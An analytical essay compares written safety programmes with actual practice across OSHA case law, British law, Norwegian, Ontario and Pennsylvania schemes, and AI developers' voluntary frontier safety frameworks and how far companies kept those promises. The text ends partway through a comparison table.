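OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard requires employers to train staff about the hazardous chemicals in their work area when they start the job and whenever a new chemical hazard is introduced. Employers must also tell staff where to find the written hazard communication programme, and must show it to any employee who asks.

The directive weakens this right to read the programme. A well-trained worker who asks for the document may find that her employer never wrote one, and an inspector would treat this as too minor to cite. She would know how to handle the solvent, but she could not check the employer's other arrangements. These include how it will warn outside contractors about chemicals on the site, which the programme should explain and her own training might not cover.

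The rule on emergency action plans more clearly puts communication ahead of the document. Where another OSHA standard requires such a plan, the employer must write it down, keep it in the workplace and let employees review it. The employer must also go through the plan with each employee when they start the job, when their responsibilities under it change, and when the plan changes. An employer with ten or fewer employees may tell them the plan orally instead of writing it down.

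A workshop with nine staff can therefore comply without any document if it tells them what to do in a fire, but a factory with 50 staff breaks the rule if it keeps its plan in the manager's drawer, however good the plan is. This makes sense for emergencies, because nobody will stop to look for the plan during a fire.

### The employee-misconduct defence

Communication also matters when an employer contests a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which is independent of OSHA. OSHA must prove that the employer knew about the dangerous condition or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* (2015), OSHA can do this by showing that the employer had no adequate safety programme. A supervisor's knowledge also generally counts as the employer's.

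An employer can defend itself by arguing that it could not have prevented its employee from breaking the rules. Under OSHRC's decision in *Secretary of Labor v. Asplundh Tree Expert Company* (Barnako, 1978), the employer must prove that it had a rule designed to prevent the violation, communicated the rule to its employees, took steps to discover breaches and effectively enforced the rule when it found them. The defence fails if the employer cannot prove all four, so a written programme alone is not enough. The defence is harder to establish if a supervisor broke the rule, because OSHRC treats this as strong evidence that the whole programme is lax.

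In OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Angel Brothers Enterprises, Ltd* (2020), the employer lost its defence because its enforcement was weak. Angel Brothers, a Texas construction company with about 1,000 employees, digs 1,200 to 1,400 excavations a year. In December 2015 one of its crews was laying a drainage pipe beside a road. For two days the crew cut the trench walls into steps to stop them collapsing. On the second day a safety manager told the foreman that the trench would soon be too close to a junction for this method, so from the next day he would have to use a trench box, whose walls protect workers from a cave-in. Both men signed a form recording the conversation.

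The next morning the trench was 8.5 feet deep, and the foreman sent a worker into it without the box, which was about 200 feet away. He later said that the worker needed to be there only briefly, and that installing the box would have blocked a neighbourhood entrance and annoyed drivers. An OSHA officer happened to drive past, and OSHA cited the company for a wilful violation and proposed a $70,000 fine.

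Angel Brothers blamed its foreman for the violation. By the time the case reached OSHRC, OSHA accepted that the company had an adequate rule and looked for violations, since the company's safety managers visited sites on at least four days out of five. The judge who first heard the case had found that the company did not communicate the rule properly, partly because the crew spoke Spanish and had no Spanish copy of the safety programme. OSHRC disagreed because an outside expert had taught the crew the excavation rules in Spanish, the company had covered them in short safety talks, and the safety manager had told the foreman exactly what to do the day before. The foreman also admitted that he knew he was breaking the rules. An employer can therefore communicate a policy without giving workers the document, as long as they learn what it requires of them.

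The company lost because it could not show that it enforced its rules. Its disciplinary policy allowed penalties ranging from a spoken warning to dismissal, but the company could document disciplining someone for a safety violation only twice, both times after an OSHA inspection. OSHA had cited the company for excavation violations after four of its last five inspections, so managers knew of at least two other violations. They produced no evidence that they had investigated those violations or disciplined anyone for them. The safety manager also frequently found smaller problems on his own visits, but apparently no one was disciplined for them. OSHRC called the question close but upheld the citation and a fine of $35,000. A federal appeals court also upheld the citation, as Whitcomb Law's *Angel Bros. v. Walsh* reported.

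An employer may have few records of discipline because its workers follow the rules. That possibility was central to the Asplundh case. An OSHA officer had found a foreman trimming trees from a bucket about 25 feet up without a safety belt. Asplundh had put its belt rule in a booklet for every employee and on a list mounted on every lift, and it held weekly safety meetings. But the judge found that the programme "never quite left the paper". He based this partly on the fact that Asplundh had never dismissed anyone for breaking the rule, and that its vice-president for safety had seen workers without belts.

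OSHRC set that decision aside by two votes to one and told the judge to reconsider the evidence. Barnako reasoned that if breaches were as rare as the company's witnesses claimed, the company might never have needed to do more than reprimand people. He also reasoned that finding a few breaches showed that managers were looking for them. Angel Brothers made a similar argument, pointing to its foreman's good record in safety audits. But it submitted no audits of its other crews, so OSHRC could not tell whether those crews needed as little discipline.

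Relying on disciplinary records gives an employer that wants to keep the defence available a reason to punish workers more often. Workers who expect punishment may then stop reporting their mistakes.

Employers have also lost cases because they could not show that workers knew the rule. In *Secretary of Labor v. Magnum Contracting Inc*, which an OSHRC judge decided in 2018, two foremen at a North Dakota steel company put a work platform on a forklift and did not chain it in place. One of them raised the other about 12 feet and drove forward. The platform slid off, and the man on it suffered three broken ribs and a partially collapsed lung. Magnum first agreed with OSHA that it had no rule against what the foremen did. Almost eight months after the accident, it produced a "recently discovered" safety manual that contained one.

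The judge inferred that a company so unfamiliar with its own rule had probably not communicated it clearly to its workers. There was some evidence that both foremen had attended safety talks on the subject. However, the talks and the manual gave inconsistent accounts of when drivers could move a platform with someone on it. The judge upheld a fine of $9,054, according to Safety and OSHA News' *Did unpreventable employee misconduct lead to worker’s broken ribs?*

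OSHRC cancelled a waterproofing company's citation for letting employees work on balconies without fall protection, according to J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guidance. The company had no written disciplinary programme and no record of disciplining anyone, but it had told its workers, including the foreman, not to work on balconies unprotected. Its workers knew this spoken rule, whereas Magnum lost with a written rule that its own managers seemed to have forgotten. OSHRC also excused the lack of disciplinary records that counted against Angel Brothers, so employers may find it hard to predict how much evidence of enforcement they need.

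Making sure the rules reach supervisors is not enough. The employer in *Complete Gen Contr v. OSHRC* had given its foremen a comprehensive safety manual, weekly safety talks and an annual class. A federal appeals court still found enough evidence to support the conclusion that the company had not adequately communicated its trenching rules to employees.

Employers can also tell workers a rule that is too vague to protect them. In OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Superior Custom Cabinet Company, Inc* (1997), a worker was walking backwards up the stairs of an unfinished house, carrying one end of a cabinet. He stepped off a landing that had no railing, fell more than 10 feet and died. The company had told its delivery crews to leave the cabinet downstairs and call the office if they could not avoid an unsafe condition. The crew leader thought a staircase without a railing could be safe if he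 stayed close to the wall. The other worker carrying the cabinet told OSHA that missing guardrails had never stopped him before.

OSHRC decided that the rule gave workers too much discretion over what counted as unsafe, and it upheld fines totalling $2,000. Decisions like this discourage vague policies, because a firm that promises only to avoid "unsafe conditions" will struggle to use that promise as a defence after an accident, even though it can easily claim to have kept it.

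Having no safety programme can count against an employer both in its defence and when the fine is set. In OSHRC's *Merritt Electric Company, Inc* (1981), a foreman and three workers were on an open platform more than 27 feet above a concrete floor, with no railing or safety belts. OSHRC rejected the misconduct defence because the company's president admitted that it had no safety programme and there was no evidence that the foreman knew the relevant rules. When setting the fine, OSHRC also treated the missing programme as a reason to doubt the company's good faith. The fine was still only $225, half of what OSHA had proposed.

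In Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, a good safety programme can help the employer before it has to prove a defence. The federal appeals court for those states does not automatically treat a supervisor's knowledge of his own violation as the employer's knowledge. OSHA must show that the violation was foreseeable, and the Congressional Research Service explains that it is not foreseeable if the employer had sufficient safety policies, training and discipline. Angel Brothers tried to rely on this rule, but OSHRC found it unclear whether it applied to a foreman who had sent someone else into the trench.

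The defence helps employers who teach and enforce their rules, but only after OSHA has found a violation. The fines are also often small. Angel Brothers' $35,000 fine would be $35 per employee at a company with 1,000 employees, which is probably less than the cost of training each one.

### Britain's duty to tell employees

Section 2(3) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to bring their health and safety policy to their staff's notice, and the policy must include the arrangements for carrying it out. A firm whose staff have never heard of its policy breaks the law even if the policy is excellent, and an inspector can prove the breach without finding a hazard or an injury.

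The Act lets employers choose how to tell workers about the policy, so a notice on the wall might be enough. Section 2(3) does not require employers to check that anyone has read or understood the policy, whereas employers in California must communicate in a form that staff readily understand. Section 2(2) partly fills this gap by separately requiring employers to provide the information, instruction, training and supervision needed to keep employees safe, so far as is reasonably practicable.

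Regulations made in 1975 exempt British employers with fewer than five employees from section 2(3), so they don't have to write a safety policy or tell staff about one. American employers with ten or fewer employees don't have to write down their emergency plan, but they must still explain it to staff. The difference may matter little in practice, because section 2(2) still requires the smallest British firms to train their staff.

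The Act came out of the Robens report of 1972, written by a government committee under Lord Robens, who had run the National Coal Board. The committee thought that Britain had too much detailed safety law, which encouraged people to see safety as a matter for government inspectors. It considered apathy the most important cause of accidents at work. It wanted employers and workers to take more responsibility themselves, and saw written safety policies as one way to achieve this. The argument resembles Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation, but puts more emphasis on workers, who can hardly share responsibility for arrangements that nobody has told them about.

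The committee also wanted companies to cover accidents and precautions in their annual reports. That would have helped the public judge a firm's safety, but it never became a general requirement. British law therefore requires employers to distribute their policies but not to publish them.

Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive or the local council enforce section 2(3). They can issue an improvement notice, which orders the employer to fix a breach by a deadline, and an employer that ignores the notice commits an offence. Breaching section 2(3) is itself an offence, for which a court can impose an unlimited fine. However, the Act prevents employees from suing for damages over a breach, so a worker whose employer never mentions the policy must rely on an inspector.

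Managers can be personally liable too. In *Armour v Skeen* (1977), a Scottish court upheld the conviction of a regional council's director of roads after a worker fell to his death from a bridge over the River Clyde. The director had not prepared a written safety policy for his department's work. The case shows that courts may treat a missing policy as a serious failing, though the case arose from a death.

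British employers can make an argument similar to the American misconduct defence. In *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), a case about gas fitters, the Court of Appeal held that an employee's isolated act of carelessness does not by itself make the employer guilty. The employer must prove that it took every reasonably practicable precaution, which includes instructing and supervising its staff. A policy that staff have never seen would be weak evidence that it had done so.

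The steep fall in deaths at work in Britain since 1974 is weak evidence about the effect of section 2(3). The Act introduced many other duties at the same time, and employment in mining and heavy industry later collapsed.

### Publishing violations

Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) provides stronger evidence that publicity can change employers' conduct. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about workplaces where it had found violations, generally when the proposed fine was above a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions). A workplace facing a $41,000 fine is probably much like one facing a $39,000 fine, but only the first was likely to be the subject of a press release. Johnson compared what happened at other workplaces located near those just above the cutoff and near those just below it. This comparison largely avoids the selection problem in the California study.

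After a press release, inspectors found about 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Those workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

Workplaces just below the cutoff also faced large fines, so the comparison separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. It is less informative about violations far from the cutoff. A press release about a $5,000 fine might attract little attention, and if OSHA issued one after every inspection, people might stop reading them.

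Publishing a safety policy is unlikely to have the same effect, because the employer writes it and describes what it intends to do. A press release gives an inspector's findings about what a named employer did, and the employer cannot edit it. If a tank-cleaning firm's crews never tested the air before climbing in, its published policy could still promise that they would. Neighbours who read the policy would learn about the promise but not the missing tests, and rival firms would have no reason to clean more safely after reading it.

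A published policy could make a later press release more damaging, because outsiders could compare the violation with the firm's promise.

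## Norway, Ontario and Pennsylvania: having a programme and carrying it out

American inspectors and judges examine case by case whether an employer taught and enforced its safety rules. Schemes in Norway, Ontario and Pennsylvania let researchers study this across hundreds or thousands of firms, because many firms took up a safety programme without fully carrying it out. Norway's scheme is mandatory for nearly every employer. The other two are voluntary, and firms that take part can get cheaper insurance. Most of the Norwegian evidence comes from surveys and inspections, so it concerns compliance, while the Ontario and Pennsylvania studies used injury claims.

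### Norway's internal control rule

In March 1980 the Alexander Kielland, a Norwegian oil platform, collapsed in a storm and 123 people died. *Regulating Systematic Occupational Health and Safety Management* (Saksvik and Quinlan, 2003) traces Norway's present system to the offshore industry's response. Oil companies had to organise and check their own safety work. This arrangement, known as internal control, is a clear case of management-based regulation, and in 1992 the government extended it to firms on land. *The ambiguity of contents and results in the Norwegian internal control* (Hovden, 1998) describes the change as giving firms direct control of safety conditions, while regulators relied mainly on auditing the firms' systems.

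The version now in force dates from 1997. The *Internal Control Regulations*, published by Arbeidstilsynet, the Norwegian labour inspectorate, list eight duties, five of which a firm must document. It must write down its safety goals, who is responsible for what, its hazards and its plans for reducing them, its routines for correcting breaches, and how it reviews the whole system. A small, low-risk firm can write much less than a chemical plant. The other three duties, which need no documentation, are to keep the relevant laws available, ensure that staff know enough about the safety work, and involve them in it. An inspector who read only the documents could miss a firm's failure to inform or involve its staff. The regulations do not require firms to publish anything.

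Saksvik, Nytrø and their colleagues surveyed Norwegian firms three times. For the third survey, in 1999, they interviewed a random, representative sample by telephone. *Systematic occupational health and safety work in Norway* (Saksvik, Torvatn and Nytrø, 2003) compares the results with those of the first two surveys. *Organizational prerequisites for the implementation of systematic health, environment and safety work* (Nytro et al., 1998) describes the first two surveys in more detail.

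| Year | Met the requirements | Under way | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8% | 25% | 67% |
| 1996 | 42% or 45% | 36% | 19% |
| 1999 | 47% | 39% | 14% |

The two papers give different figures for 1996, and the last figure for 1999 is the remainder. Between 1993 and 1996, the share of firms that had at least started to meet the requirements rose from a third to about four fifths. The rule seems the only likely cause of such a rise in three years, although there was no comparison group. Progress then nearly stopped. Over the next three years, the share that met the requirements rose by at most five percentage points, and in 1999 almost two firms in five were still partway through.

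These figures probably overstate how much daily work changed, because a manager asked by telephone about a legal duty has a reason to say the firm complies. Saksvik and Quinlan cite a separate review of the rule's first seven years, which concluded that about half of firms had adopted internal control in some form but that putting procedures into practice remained a major challenge.

Norway had about 250 inspectors for 240,000 enterprises, and they inspected 14,784 of them in 2000. At that rate, the average firm would be inspected once every 16 years. The equivalent interval in California was at least 70 years, and the RAND evaluation found little sign that uninspected employers there were learning to comply. More frequent inspections may have helped adoption in Norway, but they were still too rare to show whether most firms did what they had written. Inspectors also found the new work harder,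 because noise in a workshop is easier to measure than the quality of a management system.

### Small firms and workers' involvement

Very small firms were less likely to comply. The strongest predictor of success in the 1996 survey was having someone in the firm with professional safety training, ahead of pressure from customers, business partners and inspectors. A firm of six people seldom employs such a person. Saksvik and Quinlan report that large offshore oil and aluminium companies had adopted internal control, while smaller firms often lacked the capacity to do so.

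More recent inspection records show the same pattern without relying on managers' own accounts. Norway requires all business leaders to take safety training. *The Impact of Business Leaders' Formal Health and Safety Training* (Dahl, Rundmo and Olsen, 2022) used inspectors' checklists from 29,224 companies to compare firms that had met this duty with firms that had not. Of the firms with a trained leader, 74% had identified their hazards and assessed the risks, compared with 44% of the others. Average compliance across six basic requirements, including this one, was 88% in firms with a trained leader and 64% in the others. Larger firms also complied more.

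About 81% of the firms had a trained manager. If inspectors checked hazard assessment equally often in firms with and without one, roughly a third of all these firms had not done the assessment that the rest of a safety programme depends on. It is less certain that training caused the difference between the two groups. Dahl and colleagues controlled for company size, but a conscientious manager is more likely both to take the course and to assess hazards.

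Norwegian workers have a stronger legal position than most. Employers must introduce internal control in cooperation with them, and one survey found that 64% of enterprises had a safety representative. Even so, Saksvik and Quinlan judged the process largely top-down, with workers usually helping to check a system that managers had designed. In one of the studies they describe, problems arose when managers skipped the risk assessment and the discussion of priorities and went straight to making improvements. Some problems, such as a leaking valve, do need fixing immediately, but a firm that fixes only what somebody has just noticed may never address a more dangerous hazard elsewhere.

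### Injuries in Norway

There is much less evidence on whether the rule made Norwegian workers safer. For a systematic review of safety management systems, Canada's Institute for Work & Health screened 4,807 publications and found only nine studies good enough to use. The Norwegian evidence on outcomes such as injury and illness was of moderate quality and cross-sectional: it compared different firms at one time. This cannot separate the effect of internal control from the other advantages of well-run firms.

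Bull, Riise and Moen (2002), in *Work‐related injuries and occupational health and safety factors in smaller enterprises*, came closer to testing whether a programme protects workers. They visited small mechanical firms in Norway, where they interviewed the employer and watched production, and then tracked injuries over the next few years. They recorded twelve factors, including whether the firm had a programme for action, trained its staff and involved them in safety. Only two factors were significantly correlated with later injuries, and both were based on observations of whether people used safety equipment.

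This is consistent with the idea that safety depends on practice rather than written policy, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Small firms have few injuries, so a programme with a modest benefit could easily show no significant correlation. Programmes may also have led some workers to use the equipment. If so, that benefit would show up under equipment use, and the programme would seem to have no effect. The result does suggest that an inspector with an hour at a small workshop would learn more about its risks on the shop floor than in the office.

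### Ontario's Health and Safety Excellence program

Ontario's workers' compensation board launched its voluntary scheme in November 2019. A firm chooses safety topics for an action plan from a list that now has 41, and has up to 12 months to show that it has put the required measures in place. This requirement distinguishes firms that have only signed up from those that have carried out their plans. Firms that finish every topic at one of the three levels receive a badge and a rebate on their insurance premiums.

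*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* matched each of 1,680 participating firms with a firm that never enrolled but was similar in size, industry, earlier participation in another safety scheme and whether it had previous injury claims. It then compared how each group's rate of lost-time injuries (those that keep a worker off the job beyond the day of the accident) changed from the three years before enrolment to up to four years after it. For example, if the rate fell from 20 to 16 per 1,000 workers at participating firms and from 20 to 18 at the others, the scheme's estimated effect would be an 11% reduction, from 18 to 16, because injuries would have fallen somewhat without it.

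The table shows the estimated effects over the whole follow-up period, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Participating firms | All lost-time injuries | Excluding COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled by March 2020 | +3% (−10 to +17) | −9% (−16 to 0) |
| Enrolled April 2020 to March 2021 | −11% (−24 to +3) | −11% (−18 to −2) |
| Manufacturing | −17% (−28 to −4) | −19% (−32 to −4) |
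| Construction | −3% (−22 to +20) | −9% (−24 to +9) |
| Healthcare | +13% (−6 to +37) | +11% (−5 to +29) |
| Completed an action plan | No effect found | −9% (−17 to −2) |

The evaluators found stronger signs of improvement among firms that completed an action plan than among all enrolled firms. For the firms that completed a plan, they reported reductions of 11% in the second year and 14% in the fourth.

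However, the Ontario figures offer little evidence that carrying out the programme achieved more than joining it. With COVID-19 claims excluded, firms that completed a plan had a 9% reduction overall, and all enrolled firms had reductions of 9% and 11%. The largest yearly reduction was 15% among the firms that enrolled first and 14% among those that completed a plan. With COVID-19 claims included, neither enrolment nor completion had a clear effect. If most enrolled firms went on to complete a plan, the two groups were nearly the same firms, and we should expect similar results.

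Better claim handling may also account for some of the reduction. If an employer offers desk work the next morning to a warehouse worker with a strained back, the strain does not count as a lost-time injury. The evaluators noted that greater use of modified work may explain part of an apparent fall in injuries under a scheme in Alberta.

Matching could not remove every difference between firms that volunteered and those that did not. The scheme seemed to work best in manufacturing and in firms with at least 100 staff. The evaluators suggest this is because large manufacturers have stable workplaces and the resources to carry out a programme properly. Norway's small firms had trouble because they lacked similar advantages.

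### Pennsylvania's safety committees

Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified safety committee of managers and workers. Like a written programme, a committee can exist only on paper, with members who never meet or don't know what to look for.

Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, combined the state's unemployment insurance records for 1996 to 2006, compensation claims for 1998 to 2005 and audits of the committees for 1999 to 2007. The audits recorded whether firms followed the scheme's rules. Liu and colleagues matched participants with similar firms outside the scheme and compared the two groups' injury rates.

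The firms that joined tended to be larger, in more dangerous industries and without unions, and they had higher injury rates. The same kinds of firm were less likely to drop out. The discount may explain some of this. A firm that pays $1 million a year for insurance saves $50,000 by forming a committee, while a firm that pays $10,000 saves only $500, which may not cover the cost of staff time in meetings.

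Injuries did not fall more at participating firms than at other firms. This result is fairly convincing, because firms with bad records tend to improve anyway, so any bias left after the matching would probably have made the scheme look better than it was. But injuries did fall at firms that trained their committee members as the rules required, and participants that complied well improved more than those that complied poorly. Liu and colleagues concluded that so many firms had broken this and other rules that no overall effect could be detected.

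For example, if training the committee cuts injuries by 10%, but only one participating firm in five does the training, injuries across all participants fall by 2%. A researcher could easily miss a change that small, and an official who saw only the average would conclude that safety committees do not work.

Firms that obeyed the training rule may also have been better managed in other ways, so the study does not show that the training prevented the injuries. Still, its result is similar to the one from California, where injuries fell after citations for poor training but not after citations for lacking a written programme. Pennsylvania's evidence is better than Ontario's for distinguishing having a programme from carrying it out, because auditors checked what firms had done, and the firms that had carried out their programmes improved more than the others.

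### Legislation and enforcement compared

Three schemes provide limited evidence about laws in general. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies covering 120 attempts to prevent accidents. They rated about a third of the studies as high quality and a quarter as moderate. They found that legislation helps prevent accidents, though less than measures such as engineering changes do. Enforcement worked more consistently than legislation but had smaller effects.

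One plausible reason is that laws vary far more than inspections do, from bans on unsafe machines, which could prevent many injuries, to requirements for documents nobody uses, which could prevent none. An inspector's visit usually leads to a few corrections at one site, so its effect is dependable but limited. The review groups many kinds of law together, so its result for legislation does not measure how well a duty to write a safety programme works. Dyreborg and colleagues found too little evidence to judge audits and certification, the category closest to the schemes in Ontario and Pennsylvania. The Institute for Work & Health's *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007) had also found too few good studies to recommend for or against any particular system, though most results were favourable. Dyreborg and colleagues' review was published in 2022, but its search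 for studies ended in July 2015.

Small effects can still matter when a law covers everyone. In a country with 400,000 workplace injuries a year, a law that prevents 1% of them prevents 4,000, far more than an excellent programme at a few hundred firms could.

The most effective measures in the review physically removed the danger, especially where workers did not have to decide to use them. A guard that stops a press when someone reaches inside protects even a tired worker who has forgotten his training. Training without other measures was not effective. In California and Pennsylvania, however, training was the part of the programme most clearly linked to fewer injuries. Firms that trained people properly may have made other changes at the same time, or the training may have helped staff find hazards that the firm then removed. A written programme probably does most good when it leads a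 firm to install physical protections such as guards.

### Do safety documents crowd out safety work?

Some safety researchers think a paper programme can do harm, though the evidence so far suggests at worst that it does nothing. In 2018 Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make work safer. *Safety clutter* (2026), by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, explains that it builds up when firms duplicate checks, apply rules for dangerous jobs to people who do not need them, and turn simple precautions into long procedures. Firms can easily add a requirement after an accident, but they rarely have an occasion to remove one.

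The main harm from excess paperwork is lost time. A supervisor at a tank-cleaning firm who must fill in three overlapping forms before each job has less time to check that the air meter works. Workers who see that most paperwork is pointless may also stop taking the useful part seriously. A safety coordinator quoted in AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) described a generic, outdated policy that the firm had never withdrawn: "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now."

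Safety documents can also give false reassurance. In 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers. The plant had an elaborate management system with 11 parts, but according to Saksvik and Quinlan it did not cover how work was organised or give workers any say. A public inquiry found that these omissions had contributed significantly to the accident. Government inspectors had missed them, and Saksvik and Quinlan think that agencies are often satisfied with the existence of a system until something goes badly wrong.

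This objection applies especially to management-based regulation. When officials audit a firm's system instead of its machinery, the firm has good reason to produce whatever is easiest to audit. Raheemy and colleagues cite several researchers who blame this style of regulation for the growth of safety paperwork.

If the crowding-out were severe, injuries should rise when firms take on a new programme, but there is little sign that they did. Pennsylvania's participants did no better than other firms, and in Ontario most estimates showed either a fall or no clear change. The main exception was healthcare, where lost-time injuries in the fourth year were 41% higher than they would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 8 to 84%). The evaluators attributed the lack of benefit in healthcare to the pandemic. However, none of these studies measured how staff spent their time, and the benefits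 of a programme's useful parts could have hidden the harm from its useless ones. Ontario firms that had already been through an earlier safety scheme showed no significant reduction in injuries from the new one, while firms new to such schemes showed some. The evaluators suggest that the experienced firms already had much of what the new scheme required, in which case some of the new paperwork may well have been clutter for them.

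Raheemy and colleagues take the problem seriously but accept that nobody has established that clutter causes serious injuries. They held three focus groups with construction safety specialists and observed work at 11 building sites, but they did not measure injuries, so their study could not show this either. Their findings also weaken the case for simply scrapping documents, because most of the types of clutter they identified were useful measures that a firm had made too long, applied to the wrong jobs or put where workers could not get at them. The same checklist might protect workers on one site and waste time on another, so a firm that cuts paperwork indiscriminately may remove something that was keeping people safe.

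Raheemy and colleagues also cite research showing that serious injuries and deaths in construction mostly occur where a plan for the work was missing or not followed, or where direct protection against the hazard was missing or inadequate. That is a good reason to have a plan for each dangerous job, but it doesn't support having a general policy that nobody has revised in years. Either one would satisfy a law that requires only a document.

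## AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks

AI developers began writing safety policies in 2023, about two years before any law required them to. Nobody can count the disasters these policies have prevented, so the evidence comes from the documents, from what companies disclose about their work, and from the few cases where outsiders could see whether a company had done what it promised. Researchers can check how the promises have changed more easily than for workplace policies, because developers publish their policies and most of the old versions are still available.

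### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework sets out what a developer will do if its models become dangerous. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts: tests of what a model can do, thresholds for dangerous levels of ability, security measures against theft, and responses from restricting access to pausing development. Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own. As in management-based regulation, each company finds and manages its own risks, but no official requires or checks a purely voluntary framework.

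Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the earliest framework. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, shows how a test result should lead to action. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote the main passages, which work as follows:

1. Anthropic carried out a full assessment when a model was notably more capable, or when six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. It defined "notably" as a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.
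2. Suppose the assessment suggested that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model would then need a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in place of the baseline ASL-2.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, made the final decision. They shared it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.
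4. If Anthropic could not provide the ASL-3 protections immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. It also promised to pause the training of any model of similar ability until its security met the ASL-3 standard. Its most drastic promise was to delete a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

Anthropic's own executives made every important judgement in this sequence, including whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether a temporary measure was good enough. The company also reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if its competitors lacked equivalent ones, reasoning that its models would then add little to the total risk.

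In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each acted on thresholds in their safety frameworks, applying stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. This is the best evidence that frameworks change what companies do, but it comes from the companies' own accounts, and they might have taken the same precautions without a written policy.

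### Who promised a framework and who published one

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. These were the first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government, and they did not require a safety framework. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Among other things, the companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do.

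Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI published a trial version that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. A larger group of companies promised at a summit in Seoul that month to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Naver, a South Korean company, and Magic, an American start-up, published theirs by early July 2024. The other seven companies that have published a framework waited until the deadline. In Zhu's collection, the frameworks of Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA are all dated between 3 and 17 February 2025. NVIDIA's is dated after the summit ended. xAI's was only a draft, and the company published the final version in August.

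When Stelling and colleagues checked, six companies that had made the Seoul commitments had still not published anything: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They faced no penalty because the commitments were voluntary.

The Seoul promise probably caused some companies to write a framework, or at least to finish one, since seven documents in two weeks are hard to explain except by the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, have not published one, though companies willing to publish are also more likely to sign. The pattern resembles the early years of Norway's internal control rule, when firms adopted the paperwork quickly, and in both cases adoption is weak evidence about daily work.

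### What the documents promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They marked each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention the practice, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard, and then took a weighted average. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

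These marks look worse than they are, because the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The best provisions that AI companies have already written are a fairer comparison. A company that copied the highest-scoring provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could triple their score by using existing provisions.

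The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20% and a framework that copied the best provisions would have scored 75%. Only G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, had a formal management committee for AI risk. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept people safe.

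Other gaps were more basic. Nine companies scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of danger, and none scored more than 10%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, which makes a promise to keep risk acceptable as vague as the cabinet company's rule about unsafe conditions.

Companies also chose wording that left them free to act as they liked. Most said they "may consider" pausing development, or would do so "as appropriate". This is partly reasonable, because nobody knows exactly what precautions a future model will need. But it means outsiders cannot predict what a company will do, or claim afterwards that it broke its word.

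There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The criteria also give companies marks for having a process, whether or not it is any good. For example, a developer could earn marks for setting a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

### Whether companies keep their promises

A framework's high score is not evidence that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues took each document at face value, so a careful company that published little would score below a careless one that wrote well. Companies outside the five that lead in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) had the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation the researchers offer is that these companies face less pressure to keep their commitments, which makes ambitious ones easier to make.

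The clearest known departure involves xAI. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share those results. Grok 4 also scored higher on cyberattack tests than xAI's draft framework allowed. The final version, published the following month, omitted those thresholds. If the draft did not bind xAI, as the company could argue, then it had no binding framework when it released the model, five months after the deadline.

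Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83% and Apple 13%.

The table sets these results beside the framework scores. A dash means that the company did not sign the White House commitments.

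| Company | First framework | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | White House score (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | 83% |
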